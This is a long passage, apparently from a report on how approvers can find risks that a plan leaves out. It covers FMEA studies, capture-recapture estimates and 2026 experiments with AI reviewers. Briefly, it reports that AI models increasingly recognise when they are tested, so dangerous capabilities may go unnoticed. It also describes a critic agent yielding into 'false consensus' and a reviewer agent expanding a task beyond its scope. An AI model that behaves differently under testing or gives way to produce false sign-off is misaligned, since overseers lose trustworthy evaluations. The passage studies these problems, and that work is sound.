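Of the 63 documents, 18 mentioned the techniques. The share that used them may be a little higher, since analysts can brainstorm or check assumptions without mentioning it. The CIA and council samples consisted of longer papers, where the researchers expected to find the techniques most often. Two of the four council products mentioned them only in a box or an appendix.

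The documents that used these techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. The others tended to offer one forecast in which current trends continued, and did not question the assumptions behind it. This is encouraging for an approver, because plans usually fail when a trend changes. But the researchers judged the documents themselves, knowing which ones had used a technique, and a document can consider more outcomes and still miss the ones that matter. They call the study a pilot and draw no general conclusion from it.

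The RAND researchers also review experiments on these techniques, which had mixed results. In one of two experiments from 2000, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate, and in the other it made little difference. A 2004 experiment tried a method in which analysts list every hypothesis they can think of and look for evidence against each. The method reduced the tendency to favour one's first idea only among people with no professional background in intelligence. Two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that writing out scenarios made predictions less accurate. Defenders of the technique reply that scenarios are meant to prepare people for several futures, not to predict one. The same defence applies to a reviewer who uses scenarios to look for omitted risks, provided that nobody later treats a vivid scenario as a probable one.

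Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, used a large sample of existing studies to evaluate 12 core techniques. He found moderate to strong evidence for three of them: devil's advocacy, brainstorming and the method of competing hypotheses, which had given disappointing results in 2004. He also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis and that working face to face makes people less creative. His own experiment with 21 graduate students supported the finding about creativity but did not confirm the one about conflict. His conclusion about devil's advocacy agrees with the management experiments, but it probably provides as little evidence as they do about omitted risks.

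One in three of the 80 analysts Coulthart surveyed at an intelligence agency never used the techniques, although Congress had written them into law in 2004. Almost everyone RAND interviewed said that many analysts found the techniques too slow. In Coulthart's survey, however, analysts under time pressure were about as likely to use them as others were, while those who had received training or thought the techniques valuable used them more. With 80 people, the survey could have missed a weak effect of time pressure. Still, an organisation that wants its reviewers to use a method would do better to train them in it than to give them more time.

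### Why remembered cases give no success rate

If someone used the famous cases to estimate how often devil's advocates are right, the Israeli unit would score well. People remember the missiles in 2006 and the warnings of 2023 because disaster followed. Newspapers don't cover a September in which the unit predicted a confrontation and nothing happened, and Al Majalla's commentary suggests there were many such Septembers.

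Records also miss warnings that worked, because the predicted event never happened. If commanders had reinforced the Gaza border on 27 September and Hamas had called off its attack, the unit's papers would now look like one more false alarm, and an expensive one. Calculating a success rate requires the total number of warnings, the number that came true, and some idea of whether the warnings people acted on would otherwise have come true. Collections of memorable cases give only a partial count of the warnings that came true.

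The missing total matters because it determines how much attention each warning should get. If a unit writes 300 dissenting papers in ten years and three correctly predict a disaster, a commander who ignores them all is right 99% of the time. But if responding to a paper costs $1 million and each disaster costs $500 million, responding to every paper costs $300 million and could save $1.5 billion. If each response costs $10 million, the total is $3 billion, and the commander is right to ignore most of the papers. A unit that is usually wrong can therefore be worth having if responding is cheap, for example if it means asking for one more week of surveillance instead of moving a brigade.

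Organisations could keep a proper record with little effort. At each review they would write down every risk the reviewers raised, how likely the reviewers thought it was, and what the approver decided. A year or two later they would add what happened. Savannah River recorded the risks. If it had also recorded what happened, its managers could have learned whether the pre-mortems found the risks that hurt their projects.

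### From a warning to a decision

Israel had found the risk, and its failure was largely in getting anyone to act on it. After officials read the Jericho Wall plan and judged it beyond Hamas's abilities, nobody told analysts to watch for signs that Hamas was putting it into practice. The judgement may have been defensible when it was made, but it stood for more than a year while camera operators watched fighters rehearse on replicas of Israeli villages and of a tank.

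A red team's indicators are useful when an approver rejects a reviewer's warning. The approver can write down which observation would reverse the decision and name somebody to look for it. For Jericho Wall, the observation might have been several battalions practising the capture of a village, which the signals unit reported in July 2023. The officer who received the report could then have compared it with a condition his superiors had already agreed on, and would not have had to persuade them that they had been wrong.

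Warnings also need to reach senior leaders without going through the people they contradict. The signals officer's email went to the divisional intelligence officer whose assessment it challenged, and he was free to dismiss it. The devil's advocate could write directly to senior decision-makers, but they did not have to answer. Some time after 3.30 on the morning of the attack, the army's chief of staff ordered intelligence to re-examine its information while doubting that Hamas wanted quiet. Hanauer and Connell describe this as the first known request of the kind from a senior leader. A battalion commander who fought that day said afterwards that with one hour's warning he could have closed the roads and had his soldiers out and equipped.

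Asking for a written answer to every risk can fail, because reviewers who submit 60 risks will get 60 one-line replies. Reviewers should mark the few risks that would change the decision if true, and the approver should ask for a dated answer to those.

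## Comparisons of risk lists made independently for the same system

An approver who compares a reviewer's list with the declared one learns which risks the reviewer found and the proposer left out, but not which risks both missed. Researchers in hospitals have had separate groups analyse the same service, which gives some idea of how much one list can miss. Software engineers have used a formula from biology to estimate how much all the reviewers missed.

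### Two teams and two antibiotics

Most of the hospital studies use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from the aerospace and car industries. A team from several professions maps a process step by step and lists the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects. They score each failure for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. The team then recommends action on the failures with the highest numbers. Because the team considers every step, one would expect FMEA to produce more consistent lists than a half-hour pre-mortem.

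In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) compared two analyses of the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, made in parallel by teams at two teaching hospitals in one English NHS trust. The teams drew similar maps of the process and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. An approver who had commissioned only one of the analyses would have received 50 scored failures and would not have learned of the 33 that only the other team listed.

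The teams also gave their failures very different scores, so they disagreed about what to fix first. Agreeing on the scores would not have made the ranking reliable, because multiplying them is a faulty method. A mild failure that happens often and a severe one that happens rarely can both score 192 (3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8). If the team raises the severity of each by one point, the mild failure rises to 256 and the severe one only to 216. An approver should therefore read the whole list, not only the items above a cut-off.

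Shebl and colleagues also compared the lists with incidents staff had reported to the trust. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 (59%) were of a type the teams had listed. The other nine were two prescriptions for the wrong route and seven omitted doses. Neither team had listed omitted doses, although staff reported them more often than any other failure. Perhaps they were too familiar to seem worth writing down. Reviewers who work from memory tend to forget dull risks, and mapping the process evidently did not prevent this.

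The 59% figure is based on few incidents and may be too high. The incidents happened before the teams met, in the trust where the members worked, so some members may have been remembering them rather than predicting them. The database is also incomplete, because staff report only some of what goes wrong.

An FMEA of lung radiotherapy at a British cancer centre did slightly better, covering 25 (66%) of the 38 incidents that staff had reported over two years (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021, *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*). Nine of the 13 it missed were delays or problems with appointment times, whereas its highest-ranked failures mostly concerned the planning, checking and aiming of the radiation.

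The way the centre drew up its list may have contributed to this. A physicist who led the exercise drafted 34 failures and sent them to the six other members, who scored them and suggested more. The group removed two and added four. The draft may have been good, but it may also have kept people from thinking of failures it left out, like the pruned fault tree for the car.

The radiotherapy analysis took about 30 hours of staff time, nearly half of it the physicist's. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a trial in hospital care for children and adolescents, staff proposed 19 topics in six months and completed eight analyses. They dropped seven for lack of time and three because the person responsible thought an analysis unnecessary. The person in charge of the unit or process always decided whether to do the analysis. If an approver leaves that decision to proposers, the plans that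 most need a review may not get one.

### Two methods in one clinic

A second method might fill some of the gaps, but few analysts use one. According to *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 49 of 62 studies used a single method and 12 used two.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, compared two methods at a London service where pharmacists monitor patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups took part, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One group spent six hours on HFMEA, a healthcare version of FMEA. The other spent two hours on the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), in which a facilitator goes through the process asking questions such as what would happen if the clinic did not obtain its list of patients. Both groups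 worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's tasks.

| | SWIFT | HFMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed | 61 | 72 |
| Also on the other group's list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly covered by the other list | 11 | 14 |
| Not on the other list | 33 | 42 |

The HFMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating. None of them had a full match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match, including writing down the wrong dose and failing to make sure the patient understands a new dose. Yet nine of the ten participants thought their own workshop had identified the most serious hazards. This is another reason not to rely on reviewers' impressions of how complete their lists are.

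The groups differed in method, people and time, so the study cannot show which of these mattered. If a partial match counts as half, each group found roughly a third of the other's risks. The two antibiotic teams, which both used FMEA, found a similar share of each other's risks (34%), so much of the difference between lists may come from the people. This comparison is rough because deciding whether two risks match takes judgement. When two of the researchers first matched the clinic's lists separately, they agreed only moderately.

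Both groups also missed some of the same risks. Earlier investigations had found that the service's most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, and that communication with family doctors was a particular problem. Neither group recorded much about this, because the diagram covered only work under the service's direct control. Neither mentioned hygiene or the safe handling of needles, although the clinic takes blood.

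A plan can limit reviewers, as the clinic's diagram did. If the plan for the hospital's weekend move does not mention the ambulance service, two reviewers who start from the plan may both forget it. Potts and colleagues suggest writing down issues outside the scope and regularly reconsidering the scope. An approver could also give one reviewer the plan's aim and the records of earlier problems, and hold back the plan until that reviewer has written a list of risks.

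### Estimating the risks that nobody found

Biologists use capture–recapture to estimate how many animals live in an area. They catch some, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch has marks, the biologists probably marked about a quarter of the whole population. In a software inspection, each inspector's list of defects serves as one catch, and a defect on two lists counts as a recaptured animal.

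Suppose reviewer A finds *a* real risks, reviewer B finds *b*, and *m* risks are on both lists. B has then found *m*/*a* of A's risks. If B has found the same share of all the plan's risks, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*.

For example, reviewer A finds 8 risks in the hospital's plan, reviewer B finds 7, and 4 are on both lists. B found half of A's risks, so B's 7 should be about half of the total, which gives 8 × 7 / 4 = 14. Together the reviewers found 8 + 7 − 4 = 11 different risks, which leaves about 3 that neither found.

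This formula tends to overestimate the total when the numbers are small, and it gives no answer when the lists share no risks. A corrected version is (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which here gives 9 × 8 / 5 − 1 = 13.4, or between 2 and 3 unseen risks. This estimate is still sensitive to how people match the lists. It rises to 17 if the approver decides that one of the four shared risks is really two different ones, and falls to 11 if the approver finds a fifth match.

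Potts and colleagues applied the corrected formula to the warfarin clinic and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two workshops had found about 110 different risks, so by this estimate both had missed about 80. The estimate counts each partial match as half a match. Counting them as full matches would give a total of about 150, and ignoring them would give about 260.

The method assumes that the set of risks stays the same, which holds if both reviewers read the same version of the plan. It also assumes that they work independently and that a reviewer is as likely to find one risk as another. This last condition rarely holds, because some risks are much easier to find than others. Suppose a plan has 20 risks, and each of two reviewers has an 80% chance of finding any of the 10 easy ones and a 10% chance of finding any of the 10 hard ones. On average, each finds 9 risks, 6.5 of which the other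 also finds, so they find 11.5 between them. The formula gives a total of 9 × 9 / 6.5, or about 12.5, which implies that they missed about one risk, when on average they missed 8.5.

Shared blind spots therefore produce too much overlap and make the estimate too low, as does discussion between reviewers before they write. Reviewers who specialise make the estimate too high, because their lists have little in common. The technician and the night-shift manager, for example, might list ten risks each and share one. The formula would then give a total of 100, mainly because the approver chose them for knowing different things about the hospital.

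False alarms also raise the estimate, since two reviewers seldom invent the same one. An approver can treat the declared list as A's list, provided the reviewer has not seen it. In the earlier example, the proposer declared six of ten real risks, and the reviewer's twelve items were five of those six, two omitted risks and five false alarms. Using only the reviewer's seven real risks, the estimate is 6 × 7 / 5 = 8.4, below the true ten. Using all twelve items, it is 14.4. Someone therefore has to check the lists for false alarms before anyone uses the formula.

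### Tests on documents with known defects

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the method on requirements documents, which set out what a piece of software must do. Each document contained between 15 and 29 known defects, and six to eight professionals at a NASA centre had inspected it separately. The researchers combined these readers into every possible team of two or more and compared each team's estimate with the true number of defects.

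With two inspectors, the three most stable formulas gave estimates that were typically 36% to 52% too low. Other formulas were closer on average but sometimes gave several times the true number. With three inspectors, the stable formulas' estimates were still about 28% to 34% too low. The researchers concluded that no formula was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. They also tried to correct small teams' estimates using the average error on the other documents, but this made some estimates too high and left others too low.

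For four or more inspectors, they recommend the jackknife, a formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it adds a fraction of the defects that only one inspector found to the total number found. For four inspectors the fraction is three-quarters, so if four reviewers find 20 risks and 8 of those are on only one list, the estimate is 20 + 6 = 26. Even without the formula, an approver can treat a large number of risks noticed by only one person as a sign that a fifth person would notice more.

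In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam had people look for mistakes in a text, and the estimates of the total were also too low. Separating the mistakes that many readers found from those that few found improved the estimate. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used defects that students had made by accident in real requirements documents. Its estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two, but they were still useful for deciding whether to inspect a document again. According to *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models*, occasional extreme errors make it hard to know whether to trust any particular estimate.

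The inspectors' own guesses may do as well. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which the median error of inspectors' estimates of how much they had found was zero. A median of zero is compatible with large errors in both directions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the confidence of the workshop participants in London. Software inspectors also learn from later testing how much they missed, while people who review plans seldom do.

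These results come from documents in which a defect is fairly definite, but the risks of a plan are harder to count. Approvers also usually have only two or three reviewers, so they should not present an estimated total as a measurement in an approval document. If the estimate is high after somebody has removed the false alarms, the approver has a good reason to ask another person to look, unless the reviewers were chosen to have very different knowledge. A low estimate is weak reassurance, because reviewers with the same blind spots would produce it too.

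### When a review finds nothing

If two reviewers each return an empty list, *ab*/*m* becomes zero divided by zero. The corrected formula gives a total of zero risks, whether or not the reviewers read the plan. To interpret an empty review, an approver needs to know how likely the reviewers were to find a risk if there was one.

Suppose 30 of 100 plans omit a serious risk, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each omission. The reviewer catches 18 and finds nothing in the other 82 plans, 12 of which (about 15%) still omit a serious risk. If the reviewer's chance were only 10%, 27 of the 97 plans with an empty review (28%) would omit one, so an empty review would barely lower the approver's initial estimate of 30%. If a second, independent reviewer who also catches 60% of omissions finds nothing, the 15% falls to about 6%. It stays at 15% if the second reviewer misses everything the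 first one missed, as a copy of the same AI model might.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns that when a red team attacks an AI model and finds no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low, because faults often escape detection, particularly when the team has limited access or resources. The outcome can also depend on who is on the team, their instructions and the number of rounds of attack. AI models have also become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

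In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed measuring how much software testers catch by planting artificial faults in a program and counting how many the testers found. Critics replied that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. An approver can use a proposer's declared risks in the same way, by withholding them from reviewers and counting how many the reviewers identify. This method has a similar weakness, because the risks a proposer declares are probably easier to think of than those the proposer omits.

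The comparison is still worth making. Suppose the proposer declared six risks, and a reviewer who has not seen them lists five of the six and no others. That reviewer was clearly capable of finding risks in this plan, so it is mildly reassuring that they found no new ones. If the reviewer lists only one of the six, the formula still gives a total of six, but the approver should send the plan to somebody else.

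## Tests of AI models as reviewers of plans

An approver can ask an AI model for a second opinion on a plan. If an AI system also wrote the plan, the approver needs to know whether the reviewer finds what the planner missed. The closest tests use program code, kitchen tasks and forecasts, because researchers can check the answers. In several of these tests the planner reviewed its own work, so the results are weaker evidence about a separate reviewer.

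Having models criticise their own answers was already a familiar idea in 2023, when the Self-Refine method had one model write, criticise and revise in turn. Qiu and Gill (2026) recount in *Adversarial Review* that by 2024 other researchers had found that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.

### A reviewer and a critic

Qiu and Gill gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since surpassed, 105 programming problems and ran its programs against hidden tests. They compared several ways of reviewing a program before the tests. Each reviewer was a separate agent running on the same model as the agent that wrote the program.

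| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| Writer criticises its own program | 1 | 77% | 35 of 57 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 of 57 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 of 57 |
| Three reviewers and an agent that combines their verdicts (MARS) | 5 | 82% | 39 of 57 |
| A reviewer and a critic (Adversarial Review) | 3 | 87% | 43 of 57 |

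One or two extra reviewers running on the writer's own model did not help. Qiu and Gill say self-critique failed because the writer and the critic are the same model and make the same mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not measure which faults each one missed. The reviewers may also have found faults that the writer failed to fix.

In Adversarial Review, a reviewer agent and a critic agent discuss a program, which stays unchanged until they finish. The reviewer lists the program's faults, and the critic checks whether each one is real and whether the reviewer missed any. An approver would want to know the same things about a reviewer's list of risks. The reviewer replies to the critic, and the exchange continues for up to five rounds until the two agree on a review. A writer agent then edits the program, and the new version goes through the same process. If the reviewer and critic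 immediately agree that nothing is wrong, the program is finished.

The gain from 77% to 87% amounts to about ten problems. By a rough calculation that treats the two runs as separate samples, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in fourteen if the methods were equally good. Some of the gain may also come from extra checking rather than from the critic. Adversarial Review checks every repair, whereas with one or two reviewers, the writer edited the program once and nobody checked the result. An approver can add this check with little effort by sending the revised plan back to the reviewers.

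The gain was smaller on 500 real faults in open-source software. Adversarial Review repaired 75.2% of them, compared with 71.6% without review and 72.6% with MARS, and it used about 4.5 times as much text as no review. One fault was in the plotting library matplotlib, where clearing a chart's axis also wiped out the settings that hid some of its labels. The agents without review and with MARS both wrote code to restore the settings afterwards, and both repairs failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review began with the same mistake, but the critic, a copy of the planner, caught it, and the agent repaired the code that had wiped the settings.

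Critics have not helped in every test. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 planning tasks described in ordinary language. Each task had a hidden formal model that could check whether every action was possible and whether the plan reached its goal. When agents had to act step by step, adding a critic did not improve on an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting.

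Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. They almost never called a possible task impossible. An approver should therefore take seriously an AI's warning that a plan cannot work, but should not be much reassured if it gives no warning. The four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was already old, so current models may recognise more impossible tasks.

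### Agreeing too soon

Qiu and Gill also tested the reviewer and critic on 100 real code changes that human reviewers had already commented on. A second model, GPT-5.2, judged which of the AI's comments matched a human's. The F1 score combines the share of the AI's comments that matched with the share of the human comments that the AI found. For example, a reviewer who makes ten comments and matches five of a human's ten scores 0.5.

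The pair that had done best at writing code did worst here. It scored 0.457, against 0.495 for a single reviewer, 0.503 for two reviewers and 0.501 for MARS. Two cases may show why. In one, the reviewer listed a real fault and two or three vague worries, and the critic accepted them all and added another guess. The judge marked three of the five comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer dismissed it without pointing to any code, the critic gave way, and the final review left out the fault.

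Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. It resembles what happened in the pilot-selection groups whose members stopped talking once they found that they all liked the same candidate. It is harder for an approver to notice, though, because two agents have signed off on the review, which looks like independent confirmation even though one gave in.

Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions. The critic now had to agree, cite code that contradicted the reviewer, or state a concern without such a citation. When the critic stated a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the fault, then keep or drop the comment. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the five. However, Qiu and Gill wrote the new instructions after studying failures on these same 100 changes, so the improvement may be smaller on new ones. The scoring also suits their purpose better than an approver's,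 because it penalizes the AI for reporting a real fault that the human reviewer missed, which is what an approver hopes an extra reviewer will do.

The rule about evidence would need adapting for plans. A reviewer can usually quote the code that contains a fault, but a plan often contains nothing to quote about a risk it omits. Suppose a critic objects that half the night staff have had no training for the hospital's weekend move. Nothing in the plan confirms or refutes this, so a reviewer who may cite only the plan can't settle it. The reviewer should either check the training records or pass the objection to the approver marked "unchecked". Keeping the whole exchange also lets the approver see which objections the critic withdrew and whether anybody answered them.

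### Planners that check their own plans

In two studies from 2026, researchers asked models to look for problems in their own plans before acting, much as people do in a pre-mortem.

In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected an agent's successes and failures on a set of practice questions. A language model compared good and bad attempts at the same question and identified the planning mistakes that separated them. After some manual pruning, three kinds of mistake remained: failing to check an answer against every condition in the question, choosing a tool that cannot do the job, and reading sources too superficially. The agent then checked each new plan against this list before carrying it out, and revised the plan if it found a match. If it made a new plan partway through a task, it checked that one too.

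They tested the method on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the percentages they report correspond to these numbers of tasks:

| Version of the agent | Tasks solved out of 165 |
|---|---|
| No reflection | 76 |
| Self-Refine | 82 |
| PreFlect without the list of past mistakes | 83 |
| PreFlect without new plans partway through | 85 |
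| Full PreFlect | 96 |

With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent solved 83 tasks without reflection and 98 with PreFlect. Looking ahead without the list of past mistakes did about as well as ordinary self-criticism, so the list seems to have mattered more than the instruction to look ahead. The two parts worked much better together than alone.

One GAIA task shows how they combine. The agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a website that no longer existed. After 14 unsuccessful steps, it planned to fetch an image of the page from an internet archive. The check showed that its browsing tool could not retrieve images, so the agent read the archived page's source code instead and found the answer. As in Klein's laptop example, a sound idea depended on equipment that could not carry it out. But the agent noticed the flaw only after 14 failed steps, and an approver would rather avoid those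 failures.

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied failures that show up only later in a plan. They had six models write step-by-step plans for 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen. Some errors stop the plan at once, such as chopping without first picking up a knife. Others, which they call latent failures, let every step succeed but spoil the result. For example, a robot might slice raw chicken, cook it, and then cut salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Many latent failures are irreversible, including this one, since no later step can remove the bacteria from the salad.

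Lu and colleagues then tried two remedies. In the first, a version of Self-Refine, the model reviewed its finished plan against a checklist and corrected it. In the second, which they call counterfactual foresight, it predicted the effects of each step before writing it down and changed the step if it saw a problem. The table gives the number of plans, out of 100, that contained at least one latent failure:

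| Model | Plain plan | After checklist review | With step-by-step foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56 | 14 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48 | 42 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52 | 46 | 43 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46 | 39 | 37 |

Lu and colleagues recommend foresight, which reduced immediate failures much more than the checklist did. For latent failures, however, the checklist worked about as well as foresight with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Those two models also had more reasoning enabled in the foresight runs than in the plain ones, which may account for some of foresight's benefit.

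The drop from 56 to 14 is encouraging, but the checklist mentioned raw meat, unwashed vegetables and stoves left on, and the simulator scored plans for contamination, unwashed food and appliances left on. GPT-5.4's results without some of the foresight instructions also suggest that directing the model to hazards produced the benefit. Instructions to keep track of objects and locations left latent failures unchanged, at about 1.1 per plan, while instructions to check for hazards halved them. An approver can expect a similar benefit when somebody has already worked out how plans of this kind go wrong, but less from the same model on an unfamiliar kind of plan.

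### Asking a model what would change its forecast

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* tested foresight without giving the model a list of known mistakes. In this study, a *crux* is a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. Knowing a plan's cruxes would help an approver see what to find out before deciding. The researchers had a model forecast the same event many times, identified cruxes from the disagreements between its forecasts, and compared them with the cruxes a model had named in advance.

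The study used 59 college basketball games and 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy. For the basketball games, GPT-5.4 nano wrote nine forecasts per game and also named the likely cruxes, so it was predicting disagreements among its own forecasts. For the Metaculus events, the smaller GPT-5 nano searched the web and wrote about 30 forecasts per event. The much more expensive GPT-5.4 named the cruxes after reading only the question, which is closer to the position of an outside reviewer.

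To compare the lists, the researchers grouped questions with the same meaning and counted how many groups contained both a predicted crux and a discovered one. They then shuffled the labels "predicted" and "discovered" to see how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same pool. In basketball the real overlap was 13.4%, against 39.2% after shuffling. On Metaculus it was 39.9%, against 70.9%. The real overlap was also lower than the shuffled overlap for three open-weight models, though the size of the gap on Metaculus changed by about ten points when the researchers drew a second set of predictions.

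The predicted questions were sensible but general. For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the predicted question was whether free throws would become decisive, but the model's forecasts differed over points such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific questions narrowed the gap by about a third in basketball. For the airline, the predicted question was whether it would keep enough cash, but the forecasts depended on details found online, such as a rival's bankruptcy and a particular measure of financial distress.

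The Metaculus predictions came from 11 different prompts, one of which was a pre-mortem. It told the model to imagine that the consensus forecast had turned out badly wrong, first by being too high and then by being too low, and to work out which assumption had failed. Another prompt told it to argue each side in turn as a devil's advocate. The main results pool the answers to all 11 prompts, so they don't show whether the pre-mortem did better than the rest. Even with a pre-mortem and a devil's advocate among the prompts, the predictions did not match.

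These cruxes are points on which forecasts disagreed, and nobody checked whether they mattered to the outcome, so a predicted question that matched none of them may still have been a good one. The study suggests that an approver could have an AI planner write its plan several times in separate conversations and look for assumptions that differ, rather than ask it what the plan depends on. If five versions of the hospital plan assume that the old records can stay available after the weekend and four assume that they cannot, somebody should find out whether they can. In basketball, five forecasts revealed 61% of the cruxes that nine did, so three or four versions would probably miss many. Plans are also harder to compare than forecasts, which each end in a probability, and the researchers leave open how to extend the method to plans.

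### Why a second model may miss the same things

If several versions of a plan rest on the same false assumption, they will agree, and comparing them will not reveal the error. This limitation also affects AI reviewers.

Models acquire many of the same assumptions because they learn from much of the same text. In the SIMMER kitchen, eggs start out dirty and should be washed before cracking. Recipes rarely mention this step, and Lu and colleagues observe that models trained on recipes tend to leave it out. A reviewer trained on the same recipes may not notice the omission. Hospitals probably have similar steps that experienced staff take without writing them down, and a planner and a reviewer that know hospitals only from documents would both miss them.

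The value of a second model as a reviewer depends on how often it misses the same risks as the planner. Suppose each model misses 30 of 100 known risks. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 9 of those misses will be shared. If they have the same blind spots, all 30 may be. Each model scores 70% in either case, so an approver cannot tell from these scores whether the second model adds anything. Shared misses also make capture–recapture estimates of the remaining risks too low.

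Studies from 2026 measured only indirectly whether models share blind spots. In SIMMER, six models from six developers made similar kinds of immediate error in similar proportions. This fits shared blind spots but does not prove them, since two models can make the same kind of error on different tasks. In the forecasting study, a model predicted the cruxes of its own forecasts only about one percentage point better than those of another model's forecasts. Changing the predictor therefore made little difference, but the study tested what models can foresee, not which facts they get wrong. Qiu and Gill used one model throughout, so their experiment cannot show whether a reviewer from another developer would have raised the 77%.

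An organisation could use its own past plans to measure how much the risks found by two models overlap. It would choose plans whose problems are now on record, leave out anything written after the event, and ask each model to list the risks. For each known problem, it would note whether the planner's model, the reviewer's model, both or neither found it. Unpublished projects make a fairer test, because models may have read about famous failures in training. The reviewer's model is worth having if it finds a good share of the problems the planner's model missed, even if it finds fewer overall.

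### False alarms and needless repairs

Reviewers that miss the same risks may still raise many others. In PreFlect, the agent judged 74% of its plans to be flawed. Nearly all the flaws it named were unchecked conditions (65%) or poor choice of tools (33%), as one would expect from an agent with a three-item list. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of these flags were right. The improvement in the final results suggests that many were useful, but an approver who received objections to three plans in four would soon need a way to tell the useful objections from the rest.

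A wrong objection wastes time and can make a good plan worse. One of the open-source tasks was to add a single new option to the astronomy library astropy. Without review, the agent added it in 24 lines and passed the tests. With Adversarial Review, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a related function separately, and the critic did not object that this was outside the task. Because the agent treated this reasonable question as an instruction, it built a feature to deal with it, removed a setting that the old code needed, and failed the tests.

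Self-review caused similar problems for some of the models in SIMMER. After the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash's average number of failures per plan rose from 2.47 to 3.01, although fewer of its plans had any failures (73 instead of 83). DeepSeek's average rose from 6.54 to 7.10. Lu and colleagues suspect that models with weaker reasoning cannot criticise themselves reliably. This may not explain Gemini's result, because its plans before the checklist had the fewest failures of the six models.

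An approver can limit the damage by keeping the reviewer's objections separate from changes to the plan. "This is outside the task" should be an acceptable reply from the planner if the approver agrees. Qiu and Gill suggest explicitly giving the critic the job of checking scope. For the hospital, a worry about next year's software contract could go on a list for later without changing the weekend's timetable.

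### A different model, different information or a dry run

Using a different model as the reviewer is the easiest change, but there is little evidence that it helps. The reviewer should at least be a strong model, since in SIMMER self-review helped GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 far more than it helped the other four models. A strong model from another developer may miss somewhat different risks, and a review costs only a few pence, so there is little reason not to try one. But it would review the same plan, so it could not detect a failed trial transfer that the plan leaves out.

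The case for giving the reviewer different information is stronger. PreFlect solved 13 more tasks with its list of past mistakes than without it. Showing GPT-5.4 a few examples of latent failures before it planned a meal reduced its failures per plan from 2.86 to 1.70. In the airline forecast, the discovered cruxes included facts from web searches that the predictor had not seen. None of these studies gave a separate reviewer information that the planner lacked, but they all suggest that a model foresees more when it has the relevant facts. The approver of the hospital plan could give the AI reviewer the help-desk log from the last system change, the results of the trial transfer and the staff rota, which the planner may not have seen. As with human reviewers, it is better to do this after the reviewer has listed risks from the plan alone.

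Where a dry run is possible, it is probably the most useful of the three, because it does not depend on a model thinking of the risk. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite earlier research in which models made their plans worse by criticizing them, while a reliable external checker improved the plans. In their own experiment, the best combination of model and instructions solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, but agents acting step by step solved at most 40%. The agents made changes far more often than they checked the current state, and most of their failures came from attempting actions that were not possible at the time. An AI planner that reports having rehearsed its own plan may therefore not have checked much along the way, so the approver should ask for the log.

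A dry run also has to include checks for the right failures. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 feedback from the simulated kitchen after every step, immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06. Latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98, because the feedback did not cover contamination and the extra steps created more chances for it. The simulator detected those failures only in its final inspection of the kitchen.

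A rehearsal of the hospital's move could go wrong in the same way. If the team watches only for error messages, a transfer that drops every appointment booked by telephone without raising an error will look like a success. Before the rehearsal, somebody other than the planner should list what has to be true on Monday morning. The list might require that the number of appointments matches the old system, that a nurse can open any of 50 records chosen at random, and that the old system still works if the new one fails. The team can then check the rehearsal's result against the list.

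## Outside reviews of AI developers' own safety arguments

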